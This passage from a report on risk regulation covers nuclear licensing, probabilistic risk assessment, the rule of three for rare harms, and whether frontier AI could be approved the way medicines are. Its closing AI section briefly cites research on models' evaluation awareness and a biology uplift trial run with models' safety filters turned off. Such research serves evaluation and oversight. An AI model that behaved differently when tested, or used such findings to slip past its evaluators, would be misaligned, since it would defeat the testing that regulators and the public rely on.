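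Inspectors can easily check whether a design meets the single-failure criterion, but the criterion takes no account of how likely each failure is, and it does not cover two machines failing for the same reason. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some cables. The cables of supposedly separate systems ran close together, so the fire disabled all the emergency core cooling on one reactor. The operators used other pumps to keep the fuel covered with water.

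### Defence in depth and the power to shut a plant

Designers know that they may have missed something, so they use several independent layers of protection to keep any single failure from causing a disaster. This approach is called defence in depth. In a typical reactor, the fuel is a ceramic that traps most of the radioactive material. It is sealed in metal tubes inside a steel vessel, and the vessel sits inside a thick concrete and steel containment building. There are also evacuation plans for the area around the plant. An NRC document describes three lines of defence: high-quality design and operation, systems that prevent accidents, and systems that limit the consequences. It puts the greatest emphasis on the first.

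The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense in depth*, part of the new licensing rules of 2026, requires layers of protection "to compensate for uncertainties in the analysis", including gaps in knowledge and weaknesses in computer models. A company may not rely on one feature alone, "no matter how robust". The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed why. It began with an ordinary breakdown and a valve that stuck open, causing a much smaller leak than the kind designers had concentrated on. The operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped.

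A licence also limits how the plant may run. For example, if one of two sets of emergency cooling equipment breaks down, the owner typically has 72 hours to repair it before the reactor must shut down. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own institute to police plants. But the NRC also stations inspectors at every site and can order a plant to close.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has shut down reactors based on analysis alone. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors to shut because a computer program used to support their licences had underestimated the force that an earthquake could put on their pipes, although nothing had broken at any of them. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

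At other times the NRC has hesitated to shut a reactor down. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year, because similar reactors had developed cracks. The owner negotiated a delay until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure.

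### Calculating the chance of an accident

Design-basis analysis can show that a plant would survive a list of accidents, but not how often something worse will happen. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff put the chance of major core damage at about 1 in 100 million for each year a reactor runs. Four years later the government's Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000.

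That study introduced probabilistic risk assessment, a way to calculate how often accidents will happen from the chances that individual parts, backups and people fail. Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety engineers, recounted the method's history in a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. In their account, analysts first estimate how often the core will be damaged, then how much radiation will escape, and finally how many people will fall ill or die.

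The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that a cooling pipe breaks once in 100 years on average, and that a plant has two emergency pumps, either of which could cool the core. Each pump fails 1 time in 100. An engineer draws a fault tree, with the accident at the top and the failures that could cause it underneath. The core loses cooling only if the pipe breaks *and* the first pump fails *and* the second pump fails. If these events are independent, their chances multiply:

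1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000 per year

Now suppose that a tenth of pump failures have a cause that strikes both pumps, such as a flood, a bad batch of bearings or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. Both pumps then fail together 1 time in 1,000, in addition to the rarer occasions when they happen to fail separately. The chance that each fails for its own reasons is 0.009, so the calculation becomes:

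1/100 × (0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009) = about 1 in 93,000 per year

The accident is roughly ten times as likely as before, although each pump is just as reliable. The table also shows the effect of adding a third identical pump, assuming that a shared cause would disable all three.

| Emergency pumps | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 1 million per year | About 1 in 100,000 per year |
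| Three | 1 in 100 million per year | About 1 in 100,000 per year |

On paper, adding a third pump makes the plant a hundred times safer, but it hardly helps if all the pumps share a weakness. A pump of a different type, in a different room and with a different power source, would help much more.

A full assessment adds up thousands of such sequences. Engineers estimate a pump's failure rate by counting how often similar pumps have failed, which is outcome evidence. They then use their knowledge of the design to work out how failures combine. Any cause they leave out adds nothing to the estimated risk. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, WASH-1400 had uncertain data on equipment reliability and overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing parts, and the NRC moved away from it in 1979. The Three Mile Island accident soon revived interest in the method, because WASH-1400 had drawn attention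 to small leaks and human error.

### The American safety goals

In 1986 the NRC published safety goals for reactors. They are statements of policy, so a plant does not lose its licence merely by missing one. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. At the death rates of the time, these limits were about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year.

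Checking a design against these figures is difficult because the result depends on the weather, the local population and how quickly people leave. NRC staff therefore use two working limits for the plant itself. Core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A large early release, in which much radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate, should occur less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

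The working limits are meant to keep a plant within the goals. NRC staff have estimated that a large early release would give the average person within a mile up to about a 3 per cent chance of an early death. If such a release happens once in 100,000 years, that person's risk is about 1 in 3 million a year, which is within the goal of 1 in 2 million. Even so, 100 reactors that only just met the core damage limit would have one core damage accident per century on average, and the world's reactors have melted down more often than that rate implies.

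Passing these tests is not enough for a licence. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that favours nuclear power, accepts in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) that risk figures alone cannot provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection. They contribute to that finding alongside other safety limits and licensing requirements.

### The British safety case

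The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally written detailed technical rules, and the applicant shows that its design complies with them. In Britain the operator writes a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator must identify what could go wrong, describe the protections and explain why they are sufficient. The Office for Nuclear Regulation assesses the argument and can refuse permission for the next step, such as loading the fuel. The operator must review the whole case about every ten years.

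British law requires operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The idea dates from a 1949 judgment about a coal mine. An employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

Suppose an accident would cost £10 billion and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. An improvement would cut that annual chance to 1 in a million for the station's remaining 40 years. The expected saving is £3.6 million, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify spending more than that. A regulator that treated costs of up to ten times the benefit as proportionate would expect the operator to spend up to £36 million. British guidance has suggested factors of this size for the most serious risks, but the law sets no fixed multiple.

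The safety regulator also published figures for the limits of tolerable risk in a 1988 report on nuclear power stations, which it revised in 1992.

| Risk of death per year | What the figure means |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any worker should normally face |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any large industrial plant should impose on a member of the public |
| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for a member of the public near a new nuclear station |
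| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable, with little need to reduce it further |

Risks between the limit and the broadly acceptable level are tolerable only if the operator has made them as low as reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has a separate target for accidents that would kill 100 people or more. Their total frequency should be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and ideally below 1 in 10 million.

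The American safety goals for individuals are close to the British "broadly acceptable" figure, so the countries differ more over who has to justify a further improvement than over how safe a plant should be. Once an American plant provides adequate protection, the NRC generally has to show that another backfit is worth its cost, whereas a British operator has to take another precaution unless it can show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit.

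### Did the burden of proof make nuclear power unaffordable?

American nuclear plants became very expensive while safety regulation was growing. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008 that plants begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. During the 1970s regulators often ordered changes to reactors already under construction, and one reactor had received 64 such demands by 1976. No company began building another plant between 1978 and 2013.

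Some of the criticism came from inside the NRC. The D.C. Circuit's 1987 opinion quotes a 1985 report by the head of the agency's own reform task force, who charged that its backfitting had cost consumers "billions of dollars" and may sometimes have made plants less safe. The critics' argument resembles Peltzman's about medicines, because people without nuclear power usually burn other fuels instead. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971 by replacing coal and gas. If strict rules kept other plants from opening, the rules may have caused more deaths than they prevented.

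Defenders of the rules reply that regulation explains only part of the cost. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke down the cost of American plants and found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervising labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules accounted for only some of that increase. On recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

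Construction problems and regulation both contributed to the delays and cost overruns at the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC took about four years to review the application and granted a licence in 2012, but the second reactor did not open until 2024. The project cost more than $35 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion. The builders had started before finishing the detailed design, and the main contractor went bankrupt. A rule about aircraft crashes also led to a redesign of the outer building. The French company EDF complains more strongly about regulation at Hinkley Point. It says British requirements led to 7,000 design changes, 35 per cent more steel and 25 per cent more concrete than the original French design.

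A serious accident is expensive too. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the 2011 Fukushima disaster would cost about ¥21.5 trillion (then nearly $190 billion), and Japan shut down all its other reactors for years. So some of what owners spend on safety protects the industry itself.

Strict rules made nuclear plants more expensive, but changing the rules or the design during construction was especially damaging because builders had to tear out finished work. Regulators and companies could have avoided some of this cost by settling the design earlier, without changing the burden of proof. The evidence therefore supports a narrower criticism than critics usually make.

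### Faster licensing in the United States

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to speed up its decisions. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* reports that the agency must decide on new reactor licences within 18 months. It has one year to decide whether an existing reactor can keep running. According to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*, the NRC had nine months to propose revised rules and 18 months to finalise them.

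The work was far from complete when the second period ended in November 2026. The NRC did not publish its main proposal for rewriting the reactor rules until 11 September, according to Newsroom America. That month its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the overhaul would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). He added that the agency would take longer than 18 months to review an application if safety required it.

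Several smaller changes did become final in the autumn:

- In October the NRC allowed applicants to reuse analyses and test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military had built as demonstrations. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* notes that a company must still identify how its commercial plant differs from the demonstration.
- In November the NRC published deadlines for hearings in which opponents challenge a licence. As The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) explains, the limits are 18, 12 or 6 months depending on complexity, and a hearing can start before NRC staff have finished their technical review.
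- Also in November, the NRC narrowed the work of its independent committee of safety experts to reviews that it considers legally required. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) gives 1 February 2027 as the starting date, unless the rule attracts significant objections.

In the largest completed reform, Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write licensing rules that would suit any type of reactor. The existing rules were written for large reactors cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions. The new rules, known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026 (NRC, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, 2026). Companies can still choose to apply under the old rules.

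Part 53 changes what an applicant has to prove. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that it leaves out the general design criteria, the list of engineering requirements for older reactors. Instead, the applicant assesses how its own design could fail and which hazards threaten it. The applicant must still analyse design-basis accidents and show that a person at the edge of the site for two hours would receive no more than 25 rem of radiation, 250 times the yearly limit for the public. Part 53 also keeps the requirement for defence in depth.

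Under Part 53, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), companies can demonstrate safety through an overall analysis of risk, reliability and layers of defence instead of meeting the single-failure criterion. This could be an improvement, since the pump example shows that a plant can satisfy the criterion and still have a serious weakness. But it replaces a simple check with a judgement about a complicated calculation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires measures of risk that are "acceptable" to the NRC, but does not set a numerical limit.

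Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reports that NRC officials expect Part 53 to shorten reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of an application. Orrick's lawyers are more cautious. They expect applicants to have more freedom but also more analysis to do, because each company has to build and defend its own safety case. In that respect, American licensing is moving closer to the British system.

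### Dropping "as low as reasonably achievable"

For about 50 years the NRC has required companies to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, even when the doses are already under the legal limits. The British ALARP duty also covers the risk of accidents. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to abolish the ALARA rule. The public could comment until the end of August, and WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the change could take effect early in 2027.

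ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation adds a risk of cancer proportional to the dose. The executive order required the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the model. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the agency kept the model because it found no scientific support for a threshold below which radiation is harmless. It proposed replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", in which precautions become stricter as doses approach the limit.

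Nieh compared ALARA to telling motorists on a road with a 55-mile-per-hour limit to drive as slowly as they reasonably can, which would leave them unsure whether to drive at 50 or 25. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, replied that removing the rule takes away companies' incentive to maintain practices that protect workers and the public. The basic annual limits stay at 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for the public. The industry's trade association told WTOP News that companies would continue to reduce doses without the rule (*As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, 2026).

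Nieh is right that the standard is vague, and a designer needs to know when to stop adding shielding. But if the NRC still believes that every dose carries some risk, cheap reductions below the limit are worth making. The NRC could have made the rule clearer by setting a price for each unit of radiation avoided, much as British operators compare costs with benefits.

### Britain's review and the objections to faster licensing

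The British government appointed a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce in 2025 under the economist John Fingleton. Its interim report in August called the regulatory system unnecessarily slow, inefficient and costly. The final report in November made 47 recommendations, including creating a single body to settle matters that now involve several regulators and giving clearer guidance on when a risk is low enough. Some of its complaints had little to do with reactor safety, such as its complaint that Hinkley Point was spending £700 million to protect fish. The government accepted the recommendations in principle and aimed to carry them out by late 2027.

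Guerra and Khlaaf object to the whole push for speed. They argue that AI companies' demand for electricity has put pressure on regulators to abandon established methods, including ALARA and the linear model, without well-tested replacements. If officials treat an AI race as a matter of national security, they may accept more risk to the public for benefits that nobody has demonstrated. Their worry about ALARA has proved better founded than their worry about the linear model, which the NRC decided to keep after they wrote.

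They also criticise plans to have AI draft licensing documents. In their view, writing a licence application forces engineers to understand why the plant is safe and to compare alternatives. They warn that even a tiny mistake could be catastrophic, which seems too strong for a plant with several independent layers of protection. However, the faulty earthquake program of 1979 affected five reactors at once, and software that repeated the same error in many applications could also affect several reactors.

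Murphy reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, believes the executive orders have compromised the NRC's independence, partly because the agency must submit rule changes to the White House for approval. Nieh rejects this and says the NRC still makes its own regulatory decisions.

The NRC is also losing the people who would judge the new kind of application. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the White House budget plan would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced staff and that interns and fellows would replace them.

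## What tests and calculations can prove about rare disasters

Trials and safety calculations both become less reliable as the harm gets rarer. A trial may be too small for the harm to appear even once. Engineers can calculate the risk of an accident before one has happened, but the calculation covers only the failures they thought of.

### The rule of three

Suppose that *n* patients take a drug and none of them suffers a particular injury. If each patient's chance of injury is *p*, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a value of *p* if it would produce such a lucky result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out is the one for which

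(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations. It works well for more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above 3 per cent, but a rate of 2 per cent is still quite possible.

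An injury-free trial of 3,000 patients rules out an injury rate above 1 in 1,000. A drug that injured 1 user in 2,000 would still have more than a one-in-five chance of injuring no one in such a trial. If 10 million people then took it, it would injure about 5,000 of them.

| Rate to rule out | Event-free experience needed |
|---|---|
| 1 injury in 1,000 patients | 3,000 patients |
| 1 injury in 10,000 patients | 30,000 patients |
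| 1 core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years | 30,000 reactor-years |
| 1 large early release in 100,000 reactor-years | 300,000 reactor-years |
| 1 catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year, so a fleet of 400 reactors would need 75 years without an accident, or 30,000 reactor-years, to show that it met the American limit on core damage. Even if 400 reactors had run continuously since 1954, the year of the Atomic Energy Act, they would have accumulated about 29,000 reactor-years by 2026, and the real total is lower because there were few reactors in the early decades. The record also includes meltdowns, and each one raises the amount of experience needed. After three accidents, the 3 in the formula becomes about 7.8, and the fleet would need about 78,000 reactor-years.

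The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate is probably lower. Suppose a new operation has caused no deaths in 30 patients, while an older one is known to kill 2 per cent. The upper limit for the new operation is 10 per cent, so a hospital that compared the two figures would reject the new operation even though none of its patients had died. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious figures can backfire in this way, and recommends using everything else that is known about the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. The upper limit is still a sensible figure for a regulator who puts the burden of proof on the developer, because it shows how much danger the developer has failed to rule out.

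The rule of three also assumes independent events and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a textbook extract. In practice this means testing the same product, in the same conditions of use, on the kind of people who will use it. Thalidomide could have passed a trial in any number of men, because the birth defects it caused came from women taking it during pregnancy. A six-month trial cannot detect an injury that takes five years to develop. Ten reactors on the same stretch of coast do not provide ten independent tests of what an earthquake would do, because one earthquake could hit them all.

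The rule also doesn't work for injuries that are common without the drug, such as the heart attacks in the Vioxx trials.

### Software that is too reliable to test

Aircraft designers face an extreme version of this problem. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). An airliner also has many systems that could fail.

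In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, and engineers testing 10,000 copies would expect to wait 114 years. They would need to see several failures to estimate the rate with any precision.

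Littlewood and Strigini asked what engineers can conclude from a test in which nothing fails. For someone who starts with no opinion about the program, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about 1 chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. To have even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the engineers would first have to test it for a billion hours without one.

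Engineers who already have good reason to trust the program can claim more. Suppose their other knowledge is worth a million hours of testing without a failure. Another 1,000 hours raises the total to 1,001,000, so nearly all their confidence comes from what they believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini accept this reasoning but doubt that software engineers usually have grounds for such strong beliefs. If all we know about a company's methods is that they have produced ten sufficiently reliable programs in a row, the same kind of calculation gives the eleventh a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

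Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the common faults show up first and the remaining ones take longer to find. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the testers increased the total testing time almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so some of the earlier testing no longer applies.

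Testing is more practical for a program that acts rarely and can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the million-year test would shrink to 16 days. But engineers would still need realistic inputs and a way to check every answer. Flight controls would take far longer to test because they handle many inputs each second.

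Some software is extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But it is hard to know that software is this reliable before millions of people depend on it. British nuclear guidance therefore required designers to assume that a safety program would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good it seemed, and to find the rest of the protection elsewhere. Aviation guidance set no numerical requirement for software errors and relied instead on good development practice, which Littlewood and Strigini thought provided far less assurance than was needed.

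### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

By 1975 American power reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years without a melted core. By the rule of three, that record puts an upper limit of about 1 in 67 per reactor-year on the chance of a core melting. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used calculation to reach an estimate of 1 in 20,000, about 300 times lower than the operating record alone could show.

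Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, which took three years and cost about $4 million. His team used fault trees and event trees, which start from a breakdown and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. The team estimated that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteor to kill 1,000 Americans, and that its accident probabilities were accurate to within a factor of about five. It admitted that there was "no way of proving" that it had considered every path to an accident, but thought it unlikely that it had missed one that would change the result much.

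The NRC then appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty. They found errors in both directions. The team had overestimated the risk by ignoring the ability to improvise, as operators had during the Browns Ferry fire, and underestimated it by dealing poorly with failures that share a cause. The reviewers also doubted the team's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

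Even so, the group called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, mainly to find out which accidents mattered most. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could give high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by operating experience. That experience then totaled about 300 reactor-years, which put the limit at 1 in 100. Adding 2,000 reactor-years from the Navy would have lowered it to about 1 in 770, but the group questioned how far naval experience applied to power stations.

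Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* accepted that the study's error ranges were much too narrow, but concluded that its risk estimate was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than 4 times too low. The NRC sided with Lewis. WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the NRC's statement that it did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable.

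### The accident record

The accident at Three Mile Island happened six months after Lewis's group reported. If American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, an estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years implied only a 1 in 50 chance of a meltdown by that time.

The study did better at predicting the kind of accident. It had drawn attention to small leaks and human error, and Lewis and colleagues had criticized the NRC for not changing its priorities accordingly. Rasmussen's team had also expected the most likely core melt to kill nobody outside the plant, and the accident had negligible effects on health.

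American reactors had run for about 2,500 reactor-years by the early 2000s. Roughly 100 have operated since, so the total is now close to 5,000. The large water-cooled reactors that the study covered have had one meltdown in that time. The table shows how likely one or more meltdowns would be over that many reactor-years at different accident rates.

| True rate of core melts per reactor-year | Chance of at least one in 5,000 reactor-years |
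|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 20,000 (Reactor Safety Study) | 22% |
| 1 in 240,000 (Science Applications' most likely figure) | 2% |
| 1 in 100 million (Atomic Energy Commission staff, 1971) | 0.005% |

The record makes the 1971 figure almost impossible to believe and is strong evidence against the figure of 1 in 240,000. It cannot show whether Rasmussen's figure was right or four times too low.

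The worldwide record looks worse. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 make three accidents in fewer than 29,000 reactor-years, or at least one in every 9,600. That is more than twice the rate in the 1975 study and slightly above the NRC's working limit of 1 in 10,000. Luck could explain some of the difference from the study's rate. If reactors melted down at that rate, there would be three or more accidents in 29,000 reactor-years about 18 per cent of the time, though the chance is smaller for the actual total, which is below 29,000.

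The result also depends on which reactors and accidents are counted. Rasmussen's team studied only the water-cooled types used in the United States, which excludes the Soviet design at Chernobyl. But anyone who leaves out Chernobyl must also leave out the trouble-free years of similar reactors. Several reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting each one gives a higher rate than counting a single accident. The NRC's limit applies to each reactor, which is a reason to count them separately. However, the same tsunami hit them all, so the failures were not independent.

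Defenders of nuclear power reply that the old record doesn't describe today's plants, because owners and regulators made changes after each accident. After Three Mile Island, for example, the NRC introduced new requirements for operator training and evacuation planning. Emergency shutdowns at American plants later fell by about 75 per cent, and no other American power reactor has melted down since. Rasmussen's team had warned against applying its figure to the reactors of 2000, which it expected to be safer.

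This reply is reasonable, but it does not establish how safe the plants have become. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without a meltdown. That record rules out only meltdown rates above about 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year. If the plants have changed so much that the old accidents no longer count, many of the trouble-free years should not count either. The case that a modern reactor meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore rests mainly on calculation.

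### Unlisted accident paths and shared causes

Lewis and colleagues considered it "conceptually impossible" to make a fault tree complete, so analysts can only argue that whatever they left out is small. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) found in *Fault Trees* that people judge such omissions poorly. They showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start, with some branches missing. People hardly noticed how much had been left out, even though each diagram had a branch for "all other problems".

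The corroded lid at Davis-Besse shows how large the resulting error can be. When the NRC let the owner delay the inspection, it accepted an estimate that the chance of core damage would rise by about 1 in 200,000. The worry was cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid, and nobody had allowed for acid eating away the lid itself. After workers found the hole, the NRC put the chance of core damage while the hole existed at about 6 in 1,000. That is more than a thousand times the earlier figure, although the two do not measure quite the same thing.

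Backup software, like backup pumps, can fail together from a shared cause. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, imagine three teams writing separate versions of a program and a computer that takes a majority vote of the results. Each version makes a mistake once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If they are not independent, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

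Experiments suggest that using separately written programs improves reliability, but much less than it would if the programs failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail too. Engineers could measure how often the programs fail together, but for very rare failures they would need the same impossibly long tests as before.

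### Using one kind of evidence to check the other

Reactor regulators can collect outcome evidence without a meltdown by counting the failures of individual parts and studying near misses, which show what combinations of failures happen in practice. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, relief valves like the one there had already stuck open at other plants, but nobody had warned the Three Mile Island operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement, and defence in depth gives some protection when both are wrong.

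Drug regulators similarly use knowledge of how a drug works. Animal studies and chemistry can point to a harm that a trial is too small to detect, or to a group of patients the trial left out. The FDA can then ask for a larger study or one aimed at those patients.

In both industries, the secondary evidence (operating records for reactors, biological mechanisms for drugs) is better at exposing a mistake than at ruling one out. A few unexpected pump failures can show that a reactor calculation is wrong, but years without an accident cannot show that an estimated accident risk of 1 in 100,000 is right. A worrying mechanism is a good reason to investigate a drug further, but a reassuring one does not prove that the drug is safe, as the heart drugs of the 1980s showed.

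## Whether AI models can be tested as medicines are

In 2023 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, urged Congress to create an FDA-like system for AI, and researchers and campaigners have since proposed several versions. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) set out the conditions that drug approval depends on and examined how far frontier AI meets them. They found large gaps but cautioned against reading their analysis as "an impossibility result", because new policies or changes in the industry could close some of those gaps.

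### Six conditions for approval

A regulator first has to know what it is approving. In medicine that is a molecule, which stays the same from year to year, so the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients who have taken it. AI models are less uniform because developers and users keep modifying them, and Carpenter and Ezell found no clear measure of how risky a model is. The United States and the European Union had both written definitions of risky models by 2024, and critics complained that these covered some systems they shouldn't and missed others.

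The regulator also has to know which company is responsible. A drug company is easy to find because it has to claim a patent and put its name on the application. The companies that train frontier models are also well known, since few can afford to do it. But other companies often build the products that people use, and they may change the safeguards without knowing enough about the model to test the result. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which spreads responsibility further. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal workings of six such models and altered the activity inside several of them.

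Tests have to measure the risk. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and reviewers know how to test for liver damage and what it can lead to. Nobody has established comparable warning signs of an AI catastrophe. Experts can list some possible harms but cannot say how likely they are, and there may be others nobody has thought of. Bank regulators had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

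The regulator then has to see the tests. The FDA is told about a human trial before it starts, as are an ethics board and the hospitals involved, and it spends six to ten months reviewing the finished drug application. AI companies can test in private, and outside testers depend on them for access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, the independent testing organisation Apollo Research had three days with Astra and could read the model's written reasoning on two of them. Apollo could not read the reasoning of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used an older model for some comparisons.

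Development also has to be visible. A secret medicine is hard to sell because insurers pay only for recognised products. Training a frontier model is also hard to hide, since it takes enormous computing power and the owners of large data centres could report it. But while a drug that never reaches the market does little harm, a thief can copy an unreleased AI model, and its developer can use it inside the company, as OpenAI did with Astra.

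Finally, the regulator must be able to enforce its decisions. Drug companies make most of their profit from new products, so they will need the FDA's approval again and have good reason to cooperate. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms. Frontier AI may remain such an industry if training costs keep rising, but cheaper methods would let smaller developers enter, and some companies might move to countries with weaker rules. Such moves would not necessarily lower standards everywhere. European drug regulation was once looser than the American system, and many observers now consider it stricter.

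A legislature could close several of these gaps by defining the regulated models, registering their developers and giving inspectors access to the tests, but it could not legislate a way to measure catastrophic risk. Carpenter and Ezell consider measurement and enforcement the greatest obstacles.

### A randomized trial with 153 novices

The closest thing so far to a drug trial of a catastrophic AI risk took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work that goes into making a virus. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

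Participants came in for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks, and worked without instruction. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

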